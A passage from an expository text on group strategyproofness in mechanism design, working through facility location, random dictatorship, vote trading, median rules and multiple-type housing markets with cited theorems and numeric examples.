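The conclusion is less bleak when each agent's cost is the distance from her home to the facility. Alon and colleagues consider a star with three arms of length 1 and an agent at the tip of each. If all three report truthfully under random dictator, each has a 1/3 chance of a facility at her own tip and a 2/3 chance of one at another tip, 2 away, so her expected cost is 4/3. If all three report the centre, the facility goes there and each has a cost of 1. As with earlier pacts, each agent has a reason to defect, because reporting her true location while the others still report the centre lowers her expected cost to 2/3. The other two then each have an expected cost of 4/3 again.

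On a line, no such pact exists, for much the same reason as under Left-Right-Middle. Any facility location between the coalition's leftmost and rightmost members minimizes the sum of those two members' distances to it, and the coalition's honest reports all fall within that range. A joint lie therefore cannot reduce the sum, so at least one of the two does not gain.

This argument again depends on cost being proportional to distance. Suppose two agents live at 0 and 1 and their costs are squared distances. Each has an expected cost of 1/2 if both report truthfully, but a cost of 1/4 if both report 1/2. Agents who especially dislike long journeys have the same reason to compromise as the friends choosing a restaurant. *Group Strategy-proof Probabilistic Voting with Single-peaked Preferences* (Morimoto, 2020) characterizes the group strategyproof lotteries that depend only on reported best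 points when preferences are single-peaked.

Alon and colleagues show that, when costs equal distances, random dictator is group strategyproof on a connected network if and only if no point has more than two branches. If a point has three or more branches, three agents can each live a short way along a different one, which recreates the star on a smaller scale. The three still gain when other agents live elsewhere, because the coalition's reports don't affect the outcome if the lottery draws someone outside it. A connected network without such a point is either a line or a circle, which leaves only the circle case to prove.

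### Why the circle is safe

If the members of a coalition all live on one semicircle, the argument for the line works, with the members at the two ends of their arc as the outermost pair. Otherwise no member is outermost. In *Walking in Circles*, Alon, Feldman and colleagues replace the outermost pair with "nearly antipodal" pairs. Two agents form such a pair if no agent lives between either of them and the point opposite the other. Since the coalition cannot affect draws that select an outsider, the proof can assume that everyone belongs to it.

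In the earlier example, the agents are at 0, 0.4 and 0.7, and their opposite points are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The agents at 0 and 0.4 are nearly antipodal. Their distances to the facility add up to 0.4, the minimum, if it is on the short arc between them, and to 0.6, the maximum, if it is on the far arc between their opposite points, from 0.5 to 0.9.

When everyone is honest, two of the three possible locations give this pair a sum of 0.4 and the third, at 0.7, gives 0.6, for a total of 1.4. For both members of the pair to gain, the three false reports must produce a lower total, so none of them can be on the far arc.

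The same holds for the other two pairs because they are also nearly antipodal. Their far arcs run from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.9 through 0 to 0.2. The three far arcs together cover the whole circle, so every report falls on at least one of them, and some pair contains an agent who does not gain. In the star, by contrast, the centre is on the shortest path between every pair of agents, so one location can suit all the pairs.

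With more agents the far arcs overlap, so the proof uses a counting argument instead. The number of nearly antipodal pairs is always odd, say $2s+1$. Each agent's home lies outside exactly $s+1$ of the far arcs, and no point on the circle lies outside more than $s+1$. Lies could benefit both members of every pair only if they increased the number of reports outside each far arc. This is impossible because honest reports already maximize the sum of these numbers over all the pairs.

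### The price of group protection

Random dictator does fairly well on total cost. Let $d_i$ be agent $i$'s distance from the best location, so that the lowest possible total cost is $C=\sum_i d_i$. If the lottery draws agent $i$, each other agent $j$ can reach the facility by way of the best location, at a distance of at most $d_i+d_j$. The total cost is then at most

$$(n-1)d_i + (C-d_i) = C+(n-2)d_i.$$

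Averaging over the $n$ possible draws gives a total distance of at most $(2-2/n)\,C$. This bound holds on every network, and the star attains it because the total distance is 4 under random dictator when agents report honestly, and 3 at the best location.

On a network without cycles, the median described by Alon and colleagues is group strategyproof and gives the lowest total cost. The procedure for finding it starts at any point and keeps moving into any branch that contains more than half the agents, until no such branch remains. On the star with three agents at the tips, this rule selects the centre when the agents report honestly, whereas under random dictator they could get the centre only by lying as a coalition.

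On networks with both cycles and branching points, group strategyproofness can force the total cost far above the minimum. A dictatorship is always group strategyproof, but with $n$ agents its total cost can be $n-1$ times the minimum, as when the dictator lives in one place and everyone else in another. Alon and colleagues conjectured that on some networks even lotteries could not do substantially better. Nguyen's *On Randomized Strategy-Proof Mechanisms without Payment for Facility Location Games* confirmed this, showing that for every small $\varepsilon>0$ there are networks on which no group strategyproof lottery has a ratio to the minimum better than $n^{1-3\varepsilon}$, which grows almost as fast as $n$. If only individual strategyproofness is required, a lottery can always keep the total cost within twice the minimum.

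Nguyen first explains the difficulty with deterministic rules. Suppose 101 agents live at separate points, each 1 away from all the others. Another point $v$ is 0.99 away from every home except agent 1's, which is 1.99 away. If the rule puts the facility at agent 1's home, the other 100 agents are each 1 away from it and would prefer $v$. To be group strategyproof, the rule must therefore not select $v$ when all 100 report living there. The reports are the same when those agents really do live at $v$, so the rule must reject $v$ then too. It must do so even though the agents' total distance to $v$ would be 1.99, and their total distance to any other point would be at least 99.

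A lottery could select $v$ with a probability close to 1, which would leave some of the liars slightly worse off than if they had been honest. Nguyen varies the distances so that this approach also fails, and shows that a group strategyproof lottery must sometimes miss a point where a large majority lives. The probability of a miss can be small, but Nguyen nests copies of the network inside one another so that the share of agents who live elsewhere is small too. The lowest possible cost is then tiny, and even rare misses produce a very large ratio.

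### A better lottery on the circle, and how two agents defeat it

Random dictator's approximation ratio on a circle approaches 2 as the number of agents grows, and Alon and colleagues conjectured that no strategyproof lottery could keep its ratio bounded away from 2. Rogowski and Dziubiński (2025), in *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle*, refute this for odd numbers of agents. Their mechanism runs either random dictator or Meir's Proportional Circle Distance (PCD) mechanism, each with probability 1/2.

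PCD also selects one of the reported locations, but with unequal probabilities. With three agents on a circle of circumference 1, it selects each agent's report with a probability equal to the length of the arc between the other two. With $2k+1$ agents, the probability is the length of the arc between the agents $k$ places before and $k$ places after that agent. These probabilities depend on the reports, so PCD is not a lottery over fixed components, but Meir proved that it is strategyproof for every odd number of agents. Its strategyproofness, like that of Left-Right-Middle, relies on costs being distances. *Unanimous and strategy-proof probabilistic rules for single-peaked preference profiles on graphs* shows that when preferences need only be single-peaked on a graph, and the graph has no dead ends, only random dictatorships are unanimous and strategyproof.

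The coin toss helps because the two components do badly in different situations. If all agents but one share a location, random dictator has a ratio of $2-2/n$, whereas PCD always selects the shared location, which is optimal. Rogowski and Dziubiński prove that the mixture's ratio is at most 7/4 for every odd number of agents. This guarantee improves on random dictator from nine agents upwards, since random dictator's ratio is already 7/4 with eight. Their computations suggest that the mixture's true ratio may be 3/2. It cannot be lower, because random dictator's ratio can be close to 2 and PCD's is never below 1. For five agents, PCD is better on its own, as *Strategyproof Facility Location for Five Agents on a Circle using PCD* proves that its ratio is exactly $7-4\sqrt2$, or about 1.34.

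The mixture is not group strategyproof. Suppose three agents live at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the first two both report 0.14. The arc between two identical reports has length zero, so PCD never selects the third agent's location. The costs change as follows:

| | Agent at 0, honest | Agent at 0, after the lie | Agent at 0.2, honest | Agent at 0.2, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.133 | 0.107 |
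| PCD | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| Mixture | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.107 | 0.083 |

Random dictator loses its group strategyproofness on the circle when it is mixed with PCD, however small PCD's probability. If the two agents report the same point between their homes, their combined cost stays the same under random dictator and falls by 0.08 under PCD. This joint lie therefore lowers their combined expected cost under any such mixture, and they can split the gain equally by choosing the right point.

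### Random serial dictatorship

In random serial dictatorship, agents choose objects one after another in a random order, so it is a lottery over serial dictatorships. Unlike the components of the tea rule, each serial dictatorship is strongly group strategyproof if no agent is indifferent between two objects, but the lottery is not even weakly group strategyproof.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank four objects $a, b, c, d$, and agents 3 and 4 rank them $b, a, d, c$. If everyone is honest, the first two agents in the order take $a$ and $b$ between them, and the last two take $c$ and $d$. Now suppose agents 1 and 2 report $a, c, b, d$ and agents 3 and 4 report $b, d, a, c$. Agents 1 and 2 then always share $a$ and $c$, and agents 3 and 4 always share $b$ and $d$. Agent 1's chances are:

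| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Joint lie | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The lie replaces a 1/12 chance of $b$ with a 1/12 chance of $a$, and a 1/12 chance of $d$ with a 1/12 chance of $c$, so she gains regardless of her exact utilities. Her chance of getting her favourite rises from 5/12 to 1/2, her chance of getting one of her top two objects stays at 1/2, and her chance of avoiding her last choice rises from 11/12 to 1. Agent 2 gains in the same way, and so do agents 3 and 4 with the objects' roles exchanged.

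The gain comes from orders in which one pair chooses first and second. If agents 1 and 2 choose in that order, an honest agent 2 takes $b$, which agents 3 and 4 both want most. Under the pact she takes $c$ instead, leaving $b$ for one of them. She loses in this order but gains in the orders where agents 3 and 4 go first and do the same for her and agent 1. If agent 1 alone reports truthfully, she keeps her 1/2 chance of $a$ and replaces a 1/12 chance of $c$ with a 1/12 chance of $b$, so the pact needs enforcement.

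Bade (2016), in *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems*, shows that the usual test for group protection also fails for lotteries. When no agent is indifferent between objects, a deterministic assignment rule is strongly group strategyproof if and only if it is strategyproof and nonbossy. Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof and nonbossy but not strongly group strategyproof. It is nonbossy because, as Bade proves, any lottery over strategyproof, nonbossy rules is nonbossy. An agent cannot gain by lying under any strategyproof component, so if her lie leaves her overall chances unchanged, it cannot have hurt her under any component either. The lie therefore leaves her chances unchanged under each component, and because each component is nonbossy, it leaves everyone else's unchanged too. This argument does not extend to coalitions, because when agents lie together,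 each can make up for a loss under one component with a gain under another.

### Fairness against group protection

Bade also proves that, with at least three agents and three objects, no group strategyproof lottery both treats equals equally and always produces an efficient assignment. Treating equals equally means that agents who report the same ranking have the same chance of getting each object.

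The proof is short enough to follow with three agents who all rank the objects in the order $a, b, c$. Each agent then gets each object with probability 1/3.

1. If only agent 1 changes her report, to $b, a, c$, efficiency means that she never gets $a$. Otherwise she could exchange it for $b$ with whoever has $b$, and by their reports both would be better off. Agents 2 and 3 therefore get $a$ with probability 1/2 each.
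2. If only agent 2 changes her report, to $a, c, b$, strategyproofness keeps her chance of $a$ at 1/3, and equal treatment then gives the other two 1/3 each as well. Efficiency means that she never gets $b$, so agents 1 and 3 get it with probability 1/2 each. Agent 1's chance of getting $a$ or $b$ is therefore 5/6.
3. If both change their reports, strategyproofness carries these figures over. Agent 1 still gets $a$ or $b$ with probability 5/6, since she has only reordered her top two, and agent 2 still gets $a$ with probability 1/2, since she has only reordered her bottom two.

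By efficiency, agent 1 now gets $b$ with probability 5/6 and $c$ otherwise, and agent 2 gets $a$ or $c$ with probability 1/2 each. Suppose agent 1 values the objects at 10, 9 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 10, 1 and 0. Agent 1's expected utility rises from 6.33 to 7.5, and agent 2's from 3.67 to 5. Agent 1 values $a$ and $b$ almost equally, so she gives up her chance of $a$, and agent 2 gives up her chance of $b$.

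Both agents profit only because their utilities happen to suit this exchange. Bade's definition of group strategyproofness is demanding because it requires protection against coalitions whatever utilities lie behind their members' rankings. Zhang (2017), in *Essays on Matching Theory*, proves the stronger result that, under some added fairness conditions, some coalition can always find a joint lie like the one in the four-agent example, from which every member gains whatever her utilities are. One condition is that an agent must have a better chance of getting her favourite object than anyone who prefers another object. Random serial dictatorship satisfies the conditions, and so does probabilistic serial, the more efficient rule that Mennle and Seuken mix with it. The journal version, *Efficient and fair assignment mechanisms are strongly group manipulable* (Zhang, 2019), reaches the same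 conclusion from a revised list of fairness conditions.

The conflict between efficiency, fairness and group strategyproofness can be avoided only in simpler problems. Zhang's thesis shows that when there are only two objects and agents cannot refuse both, an efficient lottery that meets the fairness conditions is group strategyproof. With more objects, restricting agents' preferences seldom helps. Zhang (2020) finds in *When are efficient and fair assignment mechanisms group strategy-proof?* that the conflict persists unless the preference domain has a special tier structure.

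Dividing chores is easier if agents can disagree only about whether a chore is a burden at all. Sun and Chen (2024), in *Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency*, assume that each chore has a fixed disutility, the same for every agent who minds it, and no disutility for the others. They construct a lottery that is fair and efficient both before and after the draw. It is group strategyproof in the strong sense, so a coalition cannot raise one member's expected utility without lowering another's. If a chore can have two different positive disutilities, no mechanism achieves the same fairness and efficiency, even when the agents' preferences are public.

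## Deciding several issues separately

A club that holds one vote on buying a boat and another on building a pier runs two mechanisms side by side. Suppose a member's utility is the sum of what she gets from the two decisions. If $f_k$ is the rule for issue $k$, honest reports give member $i$

$$\sum_k u_i^k(f_k(R)).$$

This is the formula for a lottery between mechanisms, without the probabilities and with issues in place of draws, so both conclusions about lotteries carry over. If each vote is strategyproof, the combination is too. But the combination need not be group strategyproof even if each vote is, because all members of a coalition can gain overall when a different member loses on each issue.

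Separable preferences are enough for individual strategyproofness, even if utilities are not additive. Preferences are separable when what a member wants on one issue does not depend on the results of the others. She then does best by getting the best result she can on each issue, and voting honestly achieves that. A member who wants the boat or the pier but not both does not have separable preferences. She should support the boat if the pier will fail and oppose it if the pier will pass, so she has to guess how the others will vote.

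### Trading votes

Suppose two voters face two proposals, and a proposal passes if at least one of them supports it. Voter 1 values the first proposal at +1 and the second at −2, and voter 2 values the first at −2 and the second at +1. A proposal that fails is worth 0 to both. If they vote honestly, each supports one proposal, both proposals pass, and each voter gets 1 − 2 = −1. If both vote against both proposals, neither passes and each voter gets 0.

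Neither voter can achieve this alone. If voter 1 withdraws her support while voter 2 votes honestly, only the second proposal passes and voter 1 gets −2. The pact is also fragile, because a voter who breaks it gets +1 and leaves her partner with −2.

If nobody is indifferent about a proposal, the vote on it is strongly group strategyproof on its own. Suppose a coalition changes the result on a single proposal by lying, and no member loses by it. Every member must then prefer the new result, so their honest votes already supported it and lying could not have helped to bring it about. The opportunity to trade votes arises only because there are two proposals. A designer who checked each vote separately would therefore miss the problem. With the tea rule, such a check could have given a warning, because its components were not strongly group strategyproof.

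Majority rule allows the same kind of trade. Three voters each have a local project. Each voter gets 3 if her own project passes and 1 for each other project that fails. If they vote honestly, every project has one supporter, so all three fail and each voter gets 2. If they all vote for every project, all three pass and each voter gets 3.

Like the pact to vote for nobody in the earlier election, this pact survives any single defector but not two. If voters 2 and 3 go back to voting honestly, project 1 fails because only voter 1 supports it, and projects 2 and 3 pass with two votes each. Voters 2 and 3 then get 4 each, and voter 1 gets 0.

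Peleg and Sudhölter use a very similar example, with values of 4, −1 and −2, to show the limit of their theorem that such rules are coalition-proof. By that theorem, some group will always break a pact like this one, and the proof shows how to find it. If a pact of all the voters changes the result on some issue, some of them must have voted against their own wishes on that issue, and enough of them would gain by taking those votes back. Peleg and Sudhölter pick the smallest group that can gain this way and show that its members still gain if they vote honestly on every issue. In the example, voters 2 and 3 form such a group.

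### Medians in the plane

The issues can also be numerical. Suppose three agents choose a location in the plane by taking the median of their reported first coordinates and, separately, the median of their reported second coordinates. Either median alone would resist manipulation by coalitions. The agents live at (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and each wants the location as close to her home as possible. Honest reports give (0, 0), which is 1 away from each of the first two agents. If these two both report (−½, −½), the outcome moves there, and their distances fall to about 0.71.

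Agent 1 already has the second coordinate she wants, and agent 2 has the first. Each gives way a little where she is satisfied and gains where she is not. If the outcome moves by $e$ in both directions, each agent's squared distance changes from 1 to

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e + 2e^2.$$

An agent loses $e^2$ by conceding and gains $2e - e^2$ from the partner's concession, so for small moves the loss is much smaller than the gain, as it was under Random Center. The third agent's distance rises from 1.41 to 2.12. The honest outcome lies inside the triangle formed by the three homes, so no other location is closer to all three. This profile therefore passes the test with the group of all agents, and only the pair can profit.

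The pact depends on how the agents measure distance. If they travel along a grid of streets, so that the distances in the two directions add up, the first two agents are 1 away from the outcome both before and after the lie, and so gain nothing. Tang, Yu and Zhao suggest in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* that coordinatewise medians are group strategyproof on such a grid, and a short argument confirms it. Suppose a coalition moves the outcome $a$ to the east and $b$ to the north. The coalition can move the median east only if some member who does not live east of the median lies about her east-west position. She loses $a$ and gains at most $b$, so she benefits only if $b$ exceeds $a$. Moving the median north likewise requires a lie from a member who does not live north of it, and she benefits only if $a$ exceeds $b$, which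 contradicts the first condition.

The protection against joint misreporting disappears with a third dimension. Tang, Yu and Zhao put five agents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The coordinatewise median is (1, 1, 1), which is 2 away from each of the first three agents. If those three all report (0, 0, 0), the outcome moves there and each is 1 away. Each of them loses on one coordinate and gains on two, so the trade benefits all three even though everyone weights the coordinates equally.

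### Why a designer cannot link the issues

Voters who trade exploit the separation between the votes. Several theorems show that linking the votes to prevent this, for instance by letting the result on one issue depend on how strongly people feel about another, would make the mechanism lose individual strategyproofness.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, study voters who choose a subset of a list of objects, such as candidates or bills. In voting by committees, each object has its own collection of winning coalitions, and the rule selects an object if its supporters form one of them. Adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Both voting examples above have this form. The collections can differ between objects. For example, the boat could need a majority, and the pier could need both a majority and the treasurer's consent. Barberà, Sonnenschein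 and Zhou prove that, when voters can have any separable preferences, these are the only strategyproof rules under which every subset is a possible outcome.

Part of the reason is easy to see for rules that depend only on which objects each voter favours. Suppose a voter could change the result on the boat by changing only her vote on the pier. If her honest vote on the pier gives the result she doesn't want on the boat, and she cares more about the boat than about everything else together, she gains by lying about the pier. Under a strategyproof rule, the result on the boat therefore cannot depend on votes on the pier. It is harder to prove that the result also cannot depend on how strongly voters feel.

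Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, prove the corresponding result for locations in a space of any dimension. They require the rule to be unanimous, meaning that if all agents have the same ideal point, the rule must select it. Under separable single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof and unanimous rule sets each coordinate of the outcome using only that coordinate of the agents' ideal points. The rule for each coordinate must be "uncompromising", so an agent whose ideal point is to the right of the outcome cannot shift the outcome by reporting a position further to the right.

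Like medians, many rules that give agents unequal power are uncompromising. Border and Jordan mention one that a consortium of oil companies adopted in 1954 to set Iran's annual output. Votes were weighted by each company's fixed share, and the consortium chose the highest level such that companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted for that level or more. If companies with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% voted for 100, 80 and 60 units, output would be 80.

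Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, extend the conclusion to issues with any number of options when preferences are strict and separable and the domain is rich, meaning roughly that it contains enough different preferences. Richness matters in the argument about the boat, which requires a voter who puts the boat above everything else.

If the domain is too narrow, a strategyproof rule need not decompose. Border and Jordan give an example with two agents in the plane who care only about straight-line distance. Agent 1's report fixes the tip of a 45-degree wedge, and the rule selects the point in the wedge closest to agent 2's report. Neither agent can gain by lying, but no choice of coordinates splits the rule into two separate decisions.

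A domain that is too wide has the opposite effect. Border and Jordan prove that if agents may have even slightly non-separable preferences, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is a dictatorship. Suppose agent 1 decides the coordinate $x$ and agent 2 decides $y$. Agent 1's ideal point is (0, 0), and she wants to minimize $x^2 + y^2 + xy$. Agent 2's ideal point is (0, 2), and she wants to minimize $x^2 + (y-2)^2$.

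If the rule takes $x$ from agent 1's ideal point and $y$ from agent 2's, it selects (0, 2). But when $y$ is 2, agent 1 would rather have $x=-1$, so she misreports. The designer could remove her incentive to do so by setting $x$ to $-y/2$, which is best for her given the $y$ agent 2 chooses. Agent 2 then influences both coordinates. If agent 2 is honest, the outcome is (−1, 2) and her cost is 1. If she reports an ideal $y$ of 1.6, the outcome is (−0.8, 1.6) and her cost falls to 0.8, so she now has an incentive to misreport.

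### What group strategyproofness leaves

The decomposition theorems leave a designer with one rule per issue, so the remaining option is to find rules that resist trades. Efficiency alone excludes most such rules. Benoît and Kornhauser (2010), in *Only a Dictatorship Is Efficient*, show that when voters have separable preferences over three or more issues, an issue-by-issue rule can be efficient at every profile only if one voter dictates all the results.

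In the proof for yes-or-no proposals, we assume that every combination of results is possible. We say that a group prevails on a proposal if it gets the result it wants when everyone else votes the other way.

1. Suppose a group prevails on one proposal and all the other voters prevail on another. Each voter then loses one of the two votes. If each cares most about the vote she lost, everyone would prefer to reverse both results. An efficient rule cannot allow this. So whenever the voters split into two groups, the same group must prevail on every proposal, whether it wants the proposal to pass or to fail.
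2. Suppose groups $A$ and $B$ both prevail, but the voters who belong to both do not. Then the group $C$ of everyone else prevails. Let $A$ win on the first proposal, $B$ on the second and $C$ on the third. Nobody belongs to all three groups, so each voter has lost at least once, and everyone may prefer to reverse all three results. The overlap between $A$ and $B$ must therefore prevail too.
3. Take the smallest group that prevails. If it had two or more members, no single member would prevail alone, so the group of everyone except that member would. By the second step, its overlap with the smallest group would also prevail, which is impossible because the overlap is smaller still. The smallest group therefore has one member, and she is a dictator.

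With only two proposals, the second step does not work, and majority rule with an odd number of voters is efficient because the two winning majorities share a voter, who gets everything she wants. But group strategyproofness still requires the second step. If $A$ wins on the first proposal and $B$ on the second, the members of $C$ can all vote against both results. If $C$ prevails, both results change, and every member of $C$ gets her way on at least one proposal where she had lost. So even with two proposals, every issue-by-issue rule that allows all combinations of results is open to a trade unless it is a dictatorship. By this result and the theorem on committees, a designer who wants group strategyproofness on separable preferences must either accept a dictator or rule out some combinations in advance.

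### Dictators for a single facility

Border and Jordan used their wedge to show that strategyproof rules need not decompose when agents care only about straight-line distance. But Tang, Yu and Zhao prove that every deterministic, unanimous and group strategyproof mechanism is a dictatorship when agents and the facility can be anywhere in a strictly convex space with at least two dimensions. Strictly convex means that the straight line between two points is the only shortest path, which is true for ordinary distance but not for distance along a street grid. Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton had already proved the result for ordinary straight-line distance.

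With two agents, the proof first shows that the outcome must lie on the line between their homes. If it were anywhere else, some point on the line would be closer to both agents, and they could get that point by both reporting it.

Suppose the outcome is agent 1's location, and agent 2 moves by less than the distance between them. Every point on the new segment between the agents, except agent 1's location, is closer to agent 2's old location than agent 1 is. If the outcome moved to such a point, agent 2 could have gained by reporting the new location while still at the old one. The outcome therefore stays the same, and by repeating such steps agent 2 can go all the way round agent 1 without changing it. On a line, agent 2 cannot reach the other side without passing through agent 1, which is why choosing the leftmost report can be group strategyproof there. A similar argument, in which agent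 1 moves, shows that the outcome is agent 1's location wherever she is.

The only remaining case is an outcome strictly between the two homes. If agent 1 moved to that outcome, strategyproofness would keep the outcome there, at her new location. She would then have to be a dictator, but the rule did not select her original home, a contradiction. This completes the case of two agents, and the general case follows by treating groups of agents as one.

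Slightly more mechanisms qualify when lotteries are allowed. If a lottery is unanimous and group strategyproof, its possible locations must all lie on the line between two agents' reports, unless the outcome is certain. Otherwise the agents could all report the same point, at or near the lottery's average location, and the facility would be closer to each of them than it is on average under the lottery. Tang, Yu and Zhao add translation invariance, which requires that if all the reports shift by the same amount, the outcome shifts by that amount too. Every lottery that satisfies the three conditions is "2-dictatorial", meaning that the facility always lies on the line between the reports of two fixed agents. Left-Right-Middle applied to two chosen agents is an example.

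Translation invariance is necessary for this result. Tang, Yu and Zhao construct a lottery that selects agent 1's location with probability 2/3 and otherwise a point on the way from agent 1 to agent 2 or agent 3, depending on which side of a fixed boundary agent 1 lives on. This lottery is unanimous and group strategyproof, but three agents influence it. It is hardly attractive, since the boundary is unrelated to anyone's preferences.

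Group protection greatly weakens the guarantee on total distance. In the plane, the coordinatewise median minimises the total distance along a street grid. Grid distance is never less than straight-line distance and never more than $\sqrt2$ times as much, so the median's total straight-line distance is at most $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) times the minimum. A dictatorship's total can be $n-1$ times the minimum, as on networks, and no 2-dictatorial lottery can guarantee better than $n/2-1$. With 101 agents, moving from individual to group protection raises the guaranteed ratio to the minimum from about 1.41 to 100 for deterministic mechanisms, and to at least 49.5 for lotteries that satisfy translation invariance.

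### Choosing an interval

A group that sets the hours of a meeting decides two issues, the start and the end, and the start must come first. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, studies rules for such choices that depend only on each agent's favourite interval. An agent likes an interval better if its endpoints move towards those of her favourite. Yu shows that a strategyproof rule must decide each endpoint by an uncompromising rule, and that the fixed parameters of the two rules must be chosen so that the start never comes after the end.

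If the number of agents is odd, taking the median start and the median end is the only rule that is strategyproof, efficient and anonymous (treating all agents alike). With an even number, no rule has all three properties. This matches the result for two yes-or-no proposals, where majority rule with an odd number of voters was efficient but still open to trades.

People can also gain by misreporting together under the median rule for intervals. Suppose three people want a meeting from 10:00 to 18:00, from 12:00 to 16:00 and from 10:00 to 16:00. The median start and end times give 10:00 to 16:00, the third person's favourite. If the first two both report 12:00 to 18:00, the meeting runs from 12:00 to 18:00. The first person now gets the end she wants but not the start, and the second gets the start she wants but not the end. Both gain if the first cares more about the end and the second cares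 more about the start. The meeting now starts and ends two hours later than the third person wants.

Yu proves that only two classes of rules are group strategyproof. A one-sided rule fixes one endpoint in advance and lets the agents decide the other. A quasi-dictatorial rule responds to only one agent, though it may limit how early or late she can set each endpoint. These are the two simplest ways to prevent a trade, since agents under a one-sided rule have only one issue to decide and the agent who decides under a quasi-dictatorial rule has nobody to trade with.

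Unlike Tang, Yu and Zhao, Yu does not require unanimity, so rules other than dictatorship survive. If every interval must be a possible outcome, the one-sided rules are excluded and the limits on the quasi-dictator must be removed. For a committee that cannot accept a dictator, the one-sided rules are more useful. The committee could, for example, always start at 10:00 and end at the median of the reported end times. This rule is anonymous and group strategyproof but sometimes inefficient, because everyone may want to start at 11:00.

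### Voters outside the trade

So far, trades have counted as failures of a mechanism. A common reply is that they can be useful, because separate majority votes ignore how much people care about each issue. A successful trade makes everybody better off when all the voters take part, as in the example with three local projects. When only some take part, it can help or harm the rest.

Suppose three voters decide on two bills by majority. Voter 1 gains 3 from bill A and loses 1 from bill B, and voter 2 gains 3 from B and loses 1 from A. Voter 3 loses $c$ from each. If everyone votes honestly, both bills fail and everyone gets 0. If voters 1 and 2 support both bills, both pass, and these two voters get 2 each while voter 3 loses $2c$. This vote trade raises the total payoff by 2 if $c$ is 1 and lowers it by 2 if $c$ is 3.

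Voter 3 loses in either case, because she was on the winning side of both honest votes. In a larger group, someone outside the trade may gain. If a fourth voter wants both bills and a fifth wants neither, both bills still fail under honest voting, by three votes to two, and the same trade passes them both. Voter 4 then gets both bills without conceding anything.

Trades that help the people who make them can even leave everyone worse off, which political scientists call the paradox of vote trading. If three voters face three such pairs of bills, with a different voter as the outsider each time, and all three trades go ahead, each voter gains 2 twice and loses $2c$ once. With $c=1$ everyone is better off by 2, but with $c=3$ everyone is worse off by 2.

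Some voting systems let a person shift influence between issues without trading votes with anyone. Under storable votes, she can save votes from one issue to use on another, and under quadratic voting, she can cast several votes on one issue at a steeply rising price. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez 2017) used the views of two samples of California residents on four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot to simulate 10,000 sets of elections for each sample. Under both systems, minorities won in 30 to 35% of the simulated samples. This is only indirect evidence about vote trading, because voters moved only their own votes and made no pacts. It suggests that intensities of preference in a real electorate differ enough to overturn majorities fairly often once voters can act on them. A minority victory raises total welfare only if the minority gains more than the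 majority loses.

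## Allocating several kinds of goods separately or one after another

A medical practice has four doctors, and each must be on call one weekend in October and one in November. The practice assigns the weekends before the summer, and by autumn some doctors want different ones. It could let them trade October weekends and November weekends separately, as the club voted separately on the boat and the pier. Unlike in the club's vote, each doctor cares only about her own weekends and can refuse any trade by keeping the ones she has.

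In *Top trading cycles*, Feng, Klaus and Klijn (2024) use these doctors as an example of a multiple-type housing market. In the standard version, every agent owns a house and a car and ends up with one of each, and no money changes hands. A bundle is one object of each kind, and no agent is indifferent between two bundles.

### Trading each kind separately

When agents trade only houses, the usual mechanism is top trading cycles. Every agent points at the owner of her favourite remaining house, the agents in each cycle trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process. This mechanism is strongly group strategyproof. Typewise top trading cycles runs it once for houses and once for cars. If preferences are separable, the typewise version is individually strategyproof for the same reason that separate votes are.

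Suppose agent 1 gains 3 from swapping houses with agent 2 and loses 1 from swapping cars, while agent 2 loses 1 from swapping houses and gains 3 from swapping cars. If both are honest, agent 1 points at her own car and agent 2 points at her own house, so there is no trade and both get 0. If both claim to want both swaps, both swaps take place and each agent gets 3 − 1 = 2.

Each agent can veto the swap she dislikes, and the pact requires both to give up their vetoes. Each also has a reason to break it. If agent 1 goes back to reporting that she prefers her own car, the agents swap only their houses, so she gets 3 and agent 2 gets −1.

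Feng and colleagues call a joint lie self-enforcing if, whenever some but not all of the liars return to honesty, none of those who return gains. They show that typewise top trading cycles allows no profitable self-enforcing lie, even if "profitable" means only that at least one member gains and none loses. The proof uses only the assumptions that the mechanism is strategyproof and nonbossy.

Suppose there were such a lie, and let the liars switch to the truth one at a time. The first to switch cannot lose, because the mechanism is strategyproof, and cannot gain, because the lie is self-enforcing. She therefore keeps the same bundle, and since the mechanism is nonbossy, so does everyone else. The same holds for each further member until one liar is left. Switching cannot hurt her, and it cannot help her either, because then the joint lie would have left her worse off than if everyone had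 been truthful. So again no one's bundle changes, and the joint lie gives the same outcome as the truth.

Four doctors in one practice can probably hold each other to such a pact. They could also report honestly and then exchange everything afterwards, which requires less trust because both sides hand over their goods at once. Such exchanges are harder to arrange with many agents. Feng (2023) notes in *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets* that finding them is computationally hard even when each agent's values are additive.

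### Trading whole bundles

Bundled top trading cycles removes the need for a pact. Agents point at each other's entire endowments, so every trade includes both the house and the car. In the example, each agent prefers the other's bundle to her own, so they swap bundles and get 2 each by reporting honestly. The mechanism is strongly group strategyproof, like top trading cycles for houses alone, because it treats each endowment as a single object. It also works when preferences are not separable, because agents only rank whole endowments.

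Under bundled trading, however, agents can no longer trade one kind of object without the other. Suppose each agent would gain 1 from swapping cars and lose 3 from swapping houses. With typewise trading, they swap only the cars and each gain 1, but with bundled trading they gain nothing. So neither mechanism is always better for everyone.

Bundling also prevents an agent from trading different goods with different partners. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the best plan for the practice has doctors 1 and 2 swap their October weekends and doctors 2 and 4 swap their November weekends. Under bundled trading, doctor 2 would have to take both weekends from the same colleague.

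### What singles out each mechanism

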